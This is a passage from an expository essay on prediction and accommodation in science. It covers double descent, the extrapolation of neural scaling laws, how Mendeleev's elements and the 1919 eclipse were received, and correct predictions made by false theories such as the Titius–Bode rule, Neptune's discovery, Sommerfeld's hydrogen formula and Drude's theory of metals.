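### Models with more parameters than data

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example exactly, errors included. Many of them still predict held-out data well, even though the spring polynomial suggests that they should predict badly.

*Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli et al., 2025) illustrates this with polynomials fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line is too simple, and a cubic does well. A polynomial of degree 20 swings widely between the points, but one of degree 1,000 does well again. This pattern is called double descent because the error on new data falls as parameters increase, then rises, then falls again.

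A polynomial with just enough coefficients to pass through every point can do so in only one way, as in the spring example. With a thousand coefficients, it can do so in infinitely many ways, and the fitting procedure determines which curve the researcher gets. Common procedures tend to produce smooth curves even when the researcher hasn't specified smoothness. Dubova and colleagues call this implicit regularisation. It is an example of what machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to settle on certain kinds of pattern when several fit the data.

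Double descent is one reason not to measure a model's flexibility by counting its parameters, and Dubova and colleagues give others. A nonlinear formula with a single parameter can produce anything from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant, while quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged matter, has many theoretical components and makes extremely precise predictions. They therefore distinguish two kinds of simplicity, having few components and being able to fit few patterns, of which only the second bears directly on overfitting.

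According to *What is overfitting* (2021), some people use "overfitting" to mean that a model's error on its training data is very different from its error on test data, and others to mean that a simpler model would predict better. A network that fits noisy examples exactly has no training error but some test error, so it may be overfitted in the first sense but not the second, if no simpler model predicts better.

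Hitchcock and Sober's main claim still holds, because they objected only to accommodation without a safeguard, and here the fitting procedure provides one. But we can no longer calculate Akaike's score and ignore the history. To find out whether a very large network has overfitted, we usually have to test it on data it was not trained on, like someone who knows that Penny predicted successfully but cannot inspect her theory.

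Dubova and colleagues leave open how well such models do in entirely new settings. Caution is warranted because a preference for smooth curves can determine the predictions between the data points without determining those beyond them. Suppose one researcher fits a polynomial and another fits a sum of sine waves that repeats over a fixed interval. Both curves may be smooth, pass through every point and nearly coincide in between. Outside that range, the polynomial eventually heads towards positive or negative infinity, while the waves repeat. The data provide no basis for choosing between the curves there, so the prediction depends entirely on the inductive bias.

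Simplicity can still help with new cases if the simplifying assumption is true. Dubova and colleagues give the example of an untested drug, for which "no effect" is a good first guess if most drugs do nothing. But it would be a mistake to assume that aspirin, which has known effects on the body, has no side effects.

### Forecasting large models from small ones

AI developers depend on extrapolated curves when they decide whether to pay for a large training run. They train a series of small models, plot the error against size, and extend the curve. The formulas they use are called neural scaling laws, and a common form is

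L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error. For a language model it is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. C is the amount of computing used in training, and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The constants A and α set how far above the floor the curve starts and how quickly it falls. All three numbers come from the small runs. Another version has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

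L(N, D) = L∞ + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

The floor causes much of the difficulty. The table compares two curves, 1.5 + 2C^(−0.2) and 1 + 2.5C^(−0.143), where C is the amount of computing in multiples of the smallest run.

| Computing | Loss with floor 1.5 | Loss with floor 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.63 | 1.35 |

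If the small runs go up to 100 and repeated runs differ by a per cent or two, a researcher cannot tell from them which curve is right. The curves' forecasts differ by 8 per cent at 10,000 and by 17 per cent at a million. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows in a simulated example that uncertainty widens with distance even when the floor is known. It also warns that changing the training method or the data can change the curve itself.

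In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues criticised earlier work, which had generally reported the parameters that best fitted the existing runs, often without checking these formulas on larger ones. They proposed choosing by extrapolation error instead, fitting a curve to the smaller runs and measuring how well it predicts the larger ones. This is Busemeyer and Wang's method with size as the only condition that changes. The paper also introduced an estimator, M4, that extrapolated more accurately than earlier methods on tasks including image classification, translation and language modelling.

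Some recent forecasts have been accurate beyond the range of the data used to fit them. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law for models of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They used 136 combinations of model size and computing budget, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computing as the largest run in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at most. *InfoLaw* (2026) gives a formula for language models that also accounts for the quality of the training text and how often it is repeated. Across new mixtures of text and models larger than those in the fit, with up to 7 billion parameters, its average error was 0.15 per cent and its largest 0.96 per cent.

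These percentages look better than they are, because much of the loss may be a floor that no larger model could remove. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) gives the loss of models that generate driving video as 0.0596 + 0.1042N^(−0.2126), with N in millions of parameters. For the largest model trained, with 1.1 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.0831, and for one with 9 billion it gives 0.0746. An error of 1 per cent in the second figure would be about 9 per cent of the predicted improvement from the extra parameters. The 9-billion figure is also a forecast that the study did not test.

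Other attempts have gone less well, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the problems. The two best-known scaling studies of language models, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how large a model to train on a given budget, and in 2024 Pearce and Song traced discrepancies between them to small-scale experiments. A 2025 survey found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on small models were unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, however, found that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune the training rigorously, though it still advises care in extrapolating them.

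A correct forecast of the loss may also be a poor guide to what people want to know. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the loss can fall smoothly while a pass-or-fail measure changes abruptly. For example, a model that must get all ten steps of a task right succeeds 11 per cent of the time if its accuracy per step is 80 per cent, 35 per cent of the time if it is 90 per cent, and 82 per cent of the time if it is 98 per cent. The same work lists distribution shift, in which the test cases come from a different source than the training data, among the things that can break a scaling law. The particle-physics forecasts extrapolated to much larger amounts of computing, but only for one family of models trained on one collection of jets, so they don't show how much worse the larger models would do on jets from a different detector.

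## How scientists weighed Mendeleev's elements and the bending of starlight

Historians have studied two predictions especially closely to see how much credit scientists actually gave them, which is a separate question from how much they deserved. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described elements that nobody had found, and in 1915 Albert Einstein calculated how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Both predictions succeeded and scientists accepted both theories, but historians and philosophers disagree about how much of that acceptance was due to the predictions' success.

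### The gaps in the periodic table

Mendeleev's table lists the elements in order of atomic weight, broken into rows so that chemically similar elements fall into the same group. According to Schindler's *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* (2014), Mendeleev worked from three rules: weights increase along the table, members of a group resemble one another, and each place holds one element. When the next known element did not fit the group next in line, he left the place empty and worked out the missing element's properties from its neighbours.

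Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figures as Mendeleev's predictions. There was one gap between calcium, with an atomic weight of 40, and titanium, with 48. He predicted 44, which is halfway between them. There were two gaps between zinc at 65 and arsenic at 75. Even spacing would put the missing elements at 68.3 and 71.7, and he predicted 68 and 72. The nearest known elements to the heavier one were silicon above it, tin below it, and zinc and arsenic in the same row. Their densities average 5.6 grams per cubic centimetre, and he predicted 5.5 for the missing element.

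The table compares Mendeleev's predictions with modern measurements. For scandium, it gives the density of the oxide because nobody isolated the pure metal until 1937.

| Element and year of discovery | Atomic weight, predicted | Atomic weight, measured | Density, predicted | Density, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, 1875 | 68 | 69.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Scandium, 1879 | 44 | 45.0 | 3.5 (oxide) | 3.9 (oxide) |
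| Germanium, 1886 | 72 | 72.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, apparently did not know of Mendeleev's prediction. He first measured gallium's density as 4.7. After learning that Mendeleev expected about 6, he realised that sodium had contaminated his sample, and a new measurement gave 5.935.

Mendeleev made several predictions that contradicted accepted measurements, which the historian Stephen Brush calls contrapredictions. Chemists of the time calculated an element's atomic weight by multiplying its equivalent weight (the amount that combines with a fixed amount of hydrogen) by its valence (a whole number that describes its combining power). They usually gave uranium a valence of 2 and a weight of 120, which would have put it between tin and antimony, where it did not fit. Mendeleev doubled the valence and got 240. He also cut beryllium's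 valence from 3 to 2, which reduced its weight from about 13.5 to 9 and placed it between lithium and boron. Chemists argued about beryllium for years before they agreed with him.

Mendeleev also made many wrong predictions. The chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri has listed 18 new elements that Mendeleev predicted in print, and about half of them do not exist. These include two gases lighter than hydrogen, one of which Mendeleev thought might be the ether. His three famous successes filled gaps with known elements on both sides, but his method failed when he extrapolated beyond the end of the table to predict the weights of gases lighter than hydrogen.

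Mendeleev's corrections to known elements had a mixed record too. Schindler reports that most of those based on a change of valence were right, but most of those based on a supposed error in the measured equivalent weight were wrong. Tellurium's measured atomic weight was 128, slightly more than iodine's 127, although its chemical properties placed it just before iodine. Mendeleev predicted that its true weight was about 125. Several chemists who knew of his prediction measured it again and got between 124 and 126, but later work showed that tellurium is heavier than iodine. The modern table avoids the problem by ordering elements by the number of protons in the nucleus.

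### Why chemists accepted the table

Maher used Mendeleev as his main historical example. By 1871 the table fitted more than 60 known elements, but the Royal Society did not give Mendeleev its Davy Medal until 1882, after the discovery of gallium and scandium. Maher, and later Lipton and Barnes, saw the timing as a sign that chemists were convinced only by the new elements.

Scerri and Worrall replied in 2001 that the speech announcing the medal praised the "marvelous regularity" that the table revealed among known elements and did not mention the predictions. The Royal Society gave the medal for the "discovery of the periodic relations of the atomic weights", and divided it between Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had published a similar table without predicting any new elements. This answers the argument from timing, but it is weaker evidence that the predictions did not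 matter, because a prize committee names the achievement it is honouring and need not explain what persuaded its members that the achievement was real.

The other evidence is how often chemists cited the table. It received three times as many citations between 1876 and 1885 as in the four years after its publication, an increase Barnes attributes to gallium. But the later period is two and a half times as long, so if these figures are totals, the yearly rate rose by only about a fifth. Schindler also reports how many of those who cited the table in the year a new element was discovered mentioned that element. For gallium it was 15 of 27, for scandium 13 of 21 and for germanium 7 of 26. Overall, 53 per cent did not mention the new element. Scerri and Worrall think it would be strange for chemists won over by a prediction to leave it out. But most of those who cited the table in the gallium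 and scandium years did mention the new element. Those who did not are a majority overall only because of germanium's year, 1886, by which time many chemists may have needed no further persuasion.

Brush argued in 1996, from his study of the periodic table's reception in America and Britain, that the novelty of Mendeleev's predictions helped the table win acceptance. By contrast, he had found no such effect in several episodes from physics and cosmology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

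Schindler's reading, a form of weak predictivism, partly supports both sides. He thinks chemists first took the table seriously because it related every element to a single quantity, atomic weight, which earlier classifications had not managed. But such coherence can result from chance or wishful thinking, and some accepted measurements contradicted the table. When new measurements agreed with Mendeleev, chemists had reason to believe that the order was real.

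Schindler's best evidence is that Mendeleev rated the correction of beryllium's weight as highly as the discovery of scandium. Mendeleev was not neutral about why other people accepted his work, and Schindler gives examples of coherence without defining it. Still, his account explains why correcting the weights of beryllium and uranium was as risky as predicting a new metal, which the dispute over the medal leaves out. Both elements were already known, but nobody knew that their accepted weights were wrong.

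### The three results of 1919

Einstein's theory says that a ray of light passing a mass M at a distance R from its centre bends by an angle, in radians, of

α = 4GM / (c²R)

For a ray that grazes the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres and R is 696,000 kilometres. The angle is then 8.49 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.75 arcseconds, about the width of a two-centimetre coin seen from 2.4 kilometres away. Half of the bending comes from treating light as if it falls like ordinary matter. The German astronomer Johann von Soldner published a similar value for this half in 1804 using only Newtonian physics, and Einstein made the same prediction in 1911. The other half comes from the curvature of space near the Sun, which Einstein added in 1915. Astronomers therefore had to distinguish between three possible results: no deflection, 0.87 arcseconds or 1.75 arcseconds.

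Einstein doubled his prediction without a measurement to guide him. A German expedition had gone to Crimea to test his earlier value during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested the astronomers. In *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, Brush (2010) points out that accurate observations would have shown twice the deflection Einstein was then predicting.

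The test needs an eclipse because the Sun's glare normally hides the stars close to it. Astronomers photograph the stars around the eclipsed Sun, photograph the same stars at night in another season, and compare their positions. Gravity should shift each star's image away from the Sun, with the biggest shifts nearest the Sun. A slight change in the telescope's magnification can also move the images outward, but that shift grows with distance from the centre of the picture, so astronomers can separate the two effects if the plate shows enough stars.

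Frank Dyson, Britain's Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions for the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in Brazil with a 4-inch backup telescope and an astrographic telescope, a type designed to photograph wide areas of sky. Arthur Eddington and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham took another astrographic telescope to Principe, an island off West Africa, where cloud spoiled all but two of their 16 plates.

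In *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (1920), Dyson, Eddington and Davidson gave probable errors of 0.12 and 0.30 arcseconds for two of the results. A probable error is the size that a random error has an even chance of exceeding. The table shows these as standard errors, which are about one and a half times as large, and includes a later remeasurement of the Sobral plates.

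| Telescope | Plates used in 1919 | Deflection, 1919 (arcseconds) | Deflection, 1979 (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.44 | not remeasured |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93, no error stated | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard errors above Einstein's value and more than six above the Newtonian one. The Principe result is closer to Einstein's value, but it is only 1.7 standard errors from the Newtonian one and would have been weak evidence by itself. The case for Einstein therefore depended on the 4-inch telescope, a backup instrument in Brazil, and on the astronomers' decision to disregard the measurements from the larger telescope beside it.

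### The plates that Dyson set aside

The larger telescope at Sobral was in focus two nights before the eclipse, but its images were blurred during the eclipse. In July it was in focus again, although nobody had adjusted it. The observers blamed the Sun's heat, which they thought had distorted the mirror that fed light into the telescope. At three o'clock the morning after the eclipse, after developing four plates, they wrote: "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." They had not yet measured any star's deflection, so their doubt was not a reaction to an awkward result.

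The blurring mattered because it made the change in magnification hard to determine. From the brightest stars, Dyson and colleagues obtained the relation

a + 0.24e = 0.0435

where a is the deflection at a fixed distance from the Sun and e is the change in scale between the eclipse plates and the July plates, both in turns of the measuring screw. Measuring the scale change from the blurred plates themselves gave e = 0.082. That leaves 0.024 for a, which corresponds to 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. If the telescope had only lost focus, the remaining causes of a scale change were known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion, which gave e = 0.020. The deflection then comes out at 1.52. The same photographs thus favoured Newton or Einstein, depending on what the heat had done to the mirror.

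Earman and Glymour (1980), in *Relativity and Eclipses*, object that the British results conflicted, that they could confirm Einstein's theory only if one ignored many of the measurements, and that even then the deflection was significantly higher than he had predicted. They contrast this with the gravitational redshift, a lengthening of the wavelength of light leaving the Sun that Einstein had also predicted. Many observers had failed to find it, and before 1919 nobody proposed discarding most of the data to save the prediction. Later critics suspected Eddington in particular, because he admired the theory and hoped that confirming it would help reconcile British and German scientists after the war.

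Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, replies that the critics are wrong to blame Eddington. Dyson supervised the measurement of the Sobral plates at Greenwich, and Eddington's handwriting appears nowhere in the surviving working notes. A letter from October 1919 shows that Eddington learned the 4-inch result from Dyson. Dyson had been sceptical of relativity and later wrote that the outcome was "contrary to my expectations".

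A critic could still fairly call Eddington's change of plan convenient. He had only five stars on each of his two usable plates, too few to measure the scale well, so he took the scale from photographs of a different part of the sky, a method he admitted he had earlier thought too risky. He defended it on the grounds that the temperature at Principe had hardly changed and that the other photographs showed no false deflection of the size he was measuring. The calculation that gave 1.52 for the blurred Sobral plates also took the scale from outside the eclipse photographs, so treating the telescopes alike would have strengthened the case for Einstein. Even a plain average of the three published results is 1.51, which is nearer to 1.75 than to 0.87.

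In 1979, staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured both sets of Sobral plates with a modern machine. The plates from the larger telescope now gave 1.55 arcseconds, close to the alternative figure from 1919. This suggests that Dyson judged the plates correctly, but it is weaker evidence that he was justified in being so confident in 1919, because he could not have known the later result.

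Nobody could have adjusted general relativity to fit the 1919 eclipse plates, so the deflection was a new fact on almost any definition. But knowing the prediction could have influenced the choice of data, a danger Dellsén warns of. Mayo uses the eclipse to argue that the severity of a test is what matters. Hudson, in *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments*, defends use-novelty against Mayo and partly restores Earman and Glymour's judgement of the episode.

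An independent repetition did more to settle the matter. William Campbell, director of the Lick Observatory in California, had reported that his team's measurements of a 1918 eclipse ruled out Einstein's value, though Dyson and colleagues considered them too inaccurate to settle the question. Campbell's colleague Robert Trumpler then observed an eclipse in Australia in 1922, and in 1923 the two announced that Einstein's prediction was right. This was stronger evidence than another success for Eddington would have been, because Lick's earlier results had pointed the other way. Since the 1970s, radio astronomers have measured the bending of signals from quasars, very bright and distant galactic centres, as the Sun passes in front of them. The measurements agree with general relativity to about 0.01 per cent.

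### Starlight and Mercury

The eclipse made Einstein famous almost immediately. In *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, Brush (1999) concludes that the eclipse also forced physicists to take general relativity seriously, including many who had ignored it. But he finds that experts considered Mercury's orbit stronger evidence for the theory than the newly discovered bending of light.

Experts had several reasons for giving Mercury's orbit more weight than the bending of starlight. Astronomers had spent decades failing to explain the orbit in other ways, so when Einstein explained it they already knew how poor the alternatives were. Rival explanations of the starlight appeared only after 1919, and it took some years to rule them out. One was that gas around the Sun refracts the light. Dyson and colleagues calculated that, at a height of one solar radius, the gas would have to bend light as strongly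 as air at roughly 1/140 of atmospheric pressure, which they thought out of the question. Others pointed out that such gas would slow passing comets. Experts also thought that Mercury tested a deeper part of the theory, since Newtonian physics could already account for half of the bending.

Brush noticed that physicists often call all three classic tests of general relativity "predictions", including the one based on Mercury's orbit, because they use the word for any fact the theory implies, whether or not it was already known. He found one physicist, Arthur Compton, who publicly claimed extra credit for predicting in advance. Compton showed in 1923 that X-rays bounce off electrons as if they were particles. He argued that this was better evidence for particles of light than the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Compton thought Einstein had invented light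 particles mainly to explain the photoelectric effect, so their success in explaining it proved little. Brush replies that Einstein did not invent them for that purpose, and that Einstein also predicted a previously unknown equation for the effect.

Explanation also seems to have been enough for physicists to accept quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg published the first version in 1925, and atomic physicists had accepted it by 1927. According to Brush, they accepted it before experimenters had confirmed its new predictions, because it explained many facts that the earlier quantum theory could not.

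Brush's findings count against the view that new predictions always outweigh known facts. They count less against the claim that novelty adds something when everything else is equal, because the evidence from starlight and the evidence from Mercury were far from equal in other respects. Astronomers knew Mercury's unexplained motion to within about 5 per cent, while the best eclipse result of 1919 had a standard error of 9 per cent. An expert could give some credit for novelty and still prefer the Mercury evidence because it was more precise and rival explanations of it had been failing for a long time.

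### How much evidence there was before 1960

By 1930 most astronomers had accepted general relativity on the strength of three tests: Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the gravitational redshift. The third was much weaker evidence than it seemed. In 1925 Walter Adams announced that he had found the redshift in light from Sirius B, a small, very dense star, and that it was about as large as Eddington had expected. Later measurements gave a value roughly four times as large, so Adams had confirmed an estimate that was badly wrong, much as chemists had confirmed Mendeleev's mistaken atomic weight for tellurium.

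Will (2014), in *Was Einstein Right?*, notes that astronomers did not reliably measure the redshift of the Sun's light until the 1960s. He adds that measuring this effect cannot distinguish general relativity from any other theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. Will calls the years from 1920 to 1960 a period of hibernation, when experimenters lacked the technology for better tests. Atomic clocks, radar and space probes then allowed many new tests, and most rival theories failed them.

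In *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics* (2024), the cosmologist James Peebles shares the worry about theories contrived to fit known facts, but he adds that one successful prediction might be an accident, and that confidence should grow with the number and variety of successes. As he has often remarked, general relativity had very few until about 1960, and its supporters relied heavily on its elegance and its explanation of Mercury's orbit. They were right about the theory, but someone who applied Peebles's standard in 1930 would have had good reason to hold back from accepting it.

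### What two cases can settle

The discovery of the new elements Mendeleev had predicted probably helped to persuade chemists, but so did his corrections to the data on known elements, and the order he found among known elements had attracted attention first. The bending of starlight led scientists to consider general relativity seriously, but experts put more weight on its explanation of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which they had known about since the nineteenth century. Both histories fit weak predictivism better than the view that novelty itself adds support to a theory.

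These two cases cannot show how scientists in general behave, and they are famous partly because the theories succeeded. Historians have written far less about theories that scientists abandoned even though their striking predictions had come true. The evidence about motives comes mostly from published papers, where scientists give the reasons they expect colleagues to accept. Even a complete record of what persuaded scientists would not show that it should have persuaded them. In the 1920s, for example, astronomers also counted Adams's measurement of Sirius B in favour of general relativity, but the measurement was later found to be wrong.

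## Correct predictions from false theories

The periodic table and general relativity have both lasted, so their successes cannot show how often false theories make correct predictions. That question matters for the scientific realists' argument that a theory's long run of correct new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strongest version of this no-miracles argument excludes facts that a theory was built to fit and applies only when no rival has a comparable record.

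In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now consider false. Vickers explains in *Sommerfeld's Miracle* that realists mostly reply that these successes were only moderately impressive, or that they supported parts of the theories that scientists still accept. A false theory that made precise new predictions is a harder test for realism.

Such a success can be a coincidence and still have an explanation. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, borrows an example from Bas van Fraassen, who met a friend at the market by coincidence, though each had a reason for being there. Physicists can often explain why a false theory gave a right answer, and the explanation affects how far anyone should have trusted the theory.

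### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Titius in 1766 and Johann Bode in 1778 published a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. In astronomical units (AU), where 1 is the Earth's average distance, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception, with a distance of 0.4 and nothing added.

| Body | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error | When found |
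|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | 3% | Already known |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% | Already known |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% | Already known |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% | Already known |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% | Already known |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | 4% | Already known |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% | 1846 |
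| Pluto | 77.2 | 39.5 | 95% | 1930 |

Uranus and Ceres are weaker evidence for the rule than they appear, because the spacing of the known planets already suggested where to look. If Uranus could have been anywhere between 12 and 40 AU, a blind guess would come within 0.4 AU of it only about once in 35 tries. But a fairer comparison is a guess that uses the known spacing. Beyond Mercury, each known planet was very roughly twice as far out as the one before, apart from a large gap between Mars and Jupiter. Doubling Saturn's distance gives 19.2 AU, and placing a planet in the gap so that the ratio of distances is the same on both sides gives 2.8 AU. The rule's success depended on the assumption that this spacing would continue, which held for one more planet and then failed.

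Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, notes that scientists now regard the rule's success as little more than a partial coincidence. The rule was an extrapolated curve with no physics behind it, and nothing in it indicated where it would fail.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier used the Titius–Bode rule to search for the planet disturbing Uranus. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović 2016), he first assumed a distance of about 38 AU, then calculated which orbit would best account for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the direction Le Verrier had given. Adams, who also started from the rule, was off by about two and a half degrees. Their other figures for the planet, which Lyons collects, were much less accurate.

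| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.2 | 37.2 | 30.1 |
| Years per orbit | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |
| Direction of the orbit's closest point to the Sun | 285° | 299° | 45° |

The predicted direction was right because it depended very little on the average distance. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it around 1822. Until then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and pulled Uranus back. The date of the change shows roughly which direction Neptune was in in 1822, whatever its distance.

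To project the planet's position from 1822 to 1846, Le Verrier also needed its speed. On a circular orbit at 36 AU, a planet would have fallen about 13 degrees behind Neptune in that time. But the orbit he calculated was elongated, and the planet was then passing near its closest point to the Sun. This put it only about 33 AU from the Sun in 1846, moving at about 2 degrees a year, close to Neptune's 2.2. The errors in distance and eccentricity therefore largely offset each other, partly because he had fitted the orbit to Uranus's motion during those same decades.

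Outside those decades, the errors no longer offset each other. By 1946, Le Verrier's orbit puts the planet more than 60 degrees from Neptune. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued in 1847 that the planet Galle had found was not the one Adams and Le Verrier had described. His objection had merit as far as the orbit was concerned, but the prediction that led to the discovery needed only Newton's law of gravity and one unseen planet pulling on Uranus. The planet exists, and Newton's law is an excellent approximation at that distance from the Sun.

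Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Mercury's unexplained motion when he proposed the planet Vulcan, which does not exist. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) reports that Edmond Lescarbault received the Légion d'honneur for claiming to have seen Vulcan, and that Le Verrier still believed in the planet when he died in 1877.

The failed assumption was that Newton's law is exact near the Sun. General relativity's correction is 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury but only about 0.002 arcseconds for Uranus, so the discovery of Neptune had tested Newton's law where its error was too small to notice. Accurate predictions for Mercury itself had not revealed the error either. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) describes how Le Verrier's tables predicted one stage of Mercury's passage across the Sun in May 1845 to within 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables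 were off by 77 seconds. A slightly false law can predict the next event very well if its parameters come from recent observations.

### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, because its electron can have only certain energies. In 1913 Niels Bohr calculated these energies by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus on one of a set of permitted orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But a powerful spectroscope shows that what looks like a single line in hydrogen's spectrum is two or more lines very close together, and Bohr's model could not explain this fine structure.

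In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld extended the model. He allowed elliptical orbits and added a second whole number, k, which sets how elongated the ellipse is. He also took account of special relativity, in which the electron's mass grows with its speed. An electron on a more elongated orbit passes closer to the nucleus and moves faster there, so its energy is slightly different. To a close approximation, his formula for the energy is

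E = −(13.6 / n²) × [1 + (α² / n²) × (n/k − 3/4)]

in electronvolts. The constant α, about 1/137, comes from the electron's charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant, so Sommerfeld had nothing to adjust to the size of the splitting. For n = 2, k can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by 0.000045 electronvolts, or one part in 75,000. Modern measurements agree with this difference to within a fraction of a per cent.

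In 1928 Paul Dirac derived the same energies from a relativistic form of quantum mechanics. In Dirac's theory the electron does not follow an orbit, and it has spin, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld did not know about. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) identifies Sommerfeld's k with j + ½ in Dirac's theory, where j measures the electron's total angular momentum, including spin. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

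Sommerfeld's formula did not fully predict the spectrum. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, points out that the formula gives energies, while a spectroscope shows the light that an electron emits when it jumps between them, so predicting the spectrum also takes a rule for which jumps occur. Physicists tried six versions of the theory with different rules between 1916 and 1926, and none matched the measurements perfectly. Most of them still trusted the theory of hydrogen, and Werner Heisenberg thought as late as February 1925 that it was "in good shape".

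One explanation for the agreement with Dirac is that two mistakes cancelled. Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave nature and its spin. Stefan Keppeler studied the effect of each in an approximate version of quantum mechanics. The wave nature adds one half to the number for the electron's orbital angular momentum, and spin adds or subtracts another half. The result is a whole number either way, as it was in Sommerfeld's theory.

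Erwin Schrödinger wrote a relativistic equation that included only one of the two corrections. It treated the electron as a wave but left out spin. *The Dirac equation* (2025) recounts that it could not reproduce Sommerfeld's formula. For n = 2, it gives a total splitting 8/3 times the correct value. Schrödinger's equation described the electron more accurately than Sommerfeld's orbits did, but it made a worse prediction.

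The other explanation is that the two theories share some of their mathematics. In 1983 the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn showed that the derivations correspond closely. In Sommerfeld's theory, relativity makes the electron's elliptical orbit slowly rotate, and Vickers argues that this rotation plays the same role as spin in Dirac's. Both effects follow from making the theories relativistic, so neither Sommerfeld nor Dirac added them as separate assumptions. Vickers concludes that Sommerfeld had enough of the right mathematical structure, even though his picture of the atom was wrong. Vickers had judged in an earlier paper, *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, that realists almost certainly could not explain the success.

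Schrödinger's failure makes it hard to say that the missing wave correction didn't matter. Vickers answers that spin is built into Dirac's equations, so nobody can remove it from the full theory to see what the wave correction does alone. This is a fair objection to the claim that there were two separate errors. But the shared mathematics explains only why the formulas agree, not how Sommerfeld reached the right mathematics by thinking about orbits, which Vickers accepts is still surprising. Physicists kept the formula and the use of relativity but abandoned the orbits.

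### Drude's electrons

Pizzochero's main example is a theory of metals that Paul Drude proposed in 1900. Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of particles that carry both electric charge and heat. The theory explained why a metal's thermal conductivity, divided by its electrical conductivity and its temperature, is nearly the same for every metal. This ratio, called the Lorenz number, is typically about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per square kelvin. Drude's theory gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but a factor-of-two error led him to publish 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is closer to the measurements.

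The Lorenz number depends on the product of the electrons' heat capacity and the square of their speed. Sommerfeld's 1928 quantum theory of metals gives a Lorenz number of 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ W Ω/K² and shows that Drude had both the heat capacity and the speed wrong. At room temperature, his value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small and his heat capacity about 100 times too large. Correcting only one of them would have made the prediction wrong by a factor of about 100.

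The size of both errors depends on the same ratio, between the energy of the fastest electrons and the typical thermal energy. This ratio varies with the metal and the temperature, but it cancels when the two quantities are multiplied, so Pizzochero seems to go too far in calling the cancellation of errors purely accidental. Drude was right that the same electrons carry both the charge and the heat, and this may be most of what he needed to get the prediction right. Pizzochero considers a defence based on shared structure but thinks it would be harder to make than for Sommerfeld's hydrogen formula, because the equations for speed and heat capacity changed so much.

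### Believing only part of a theory

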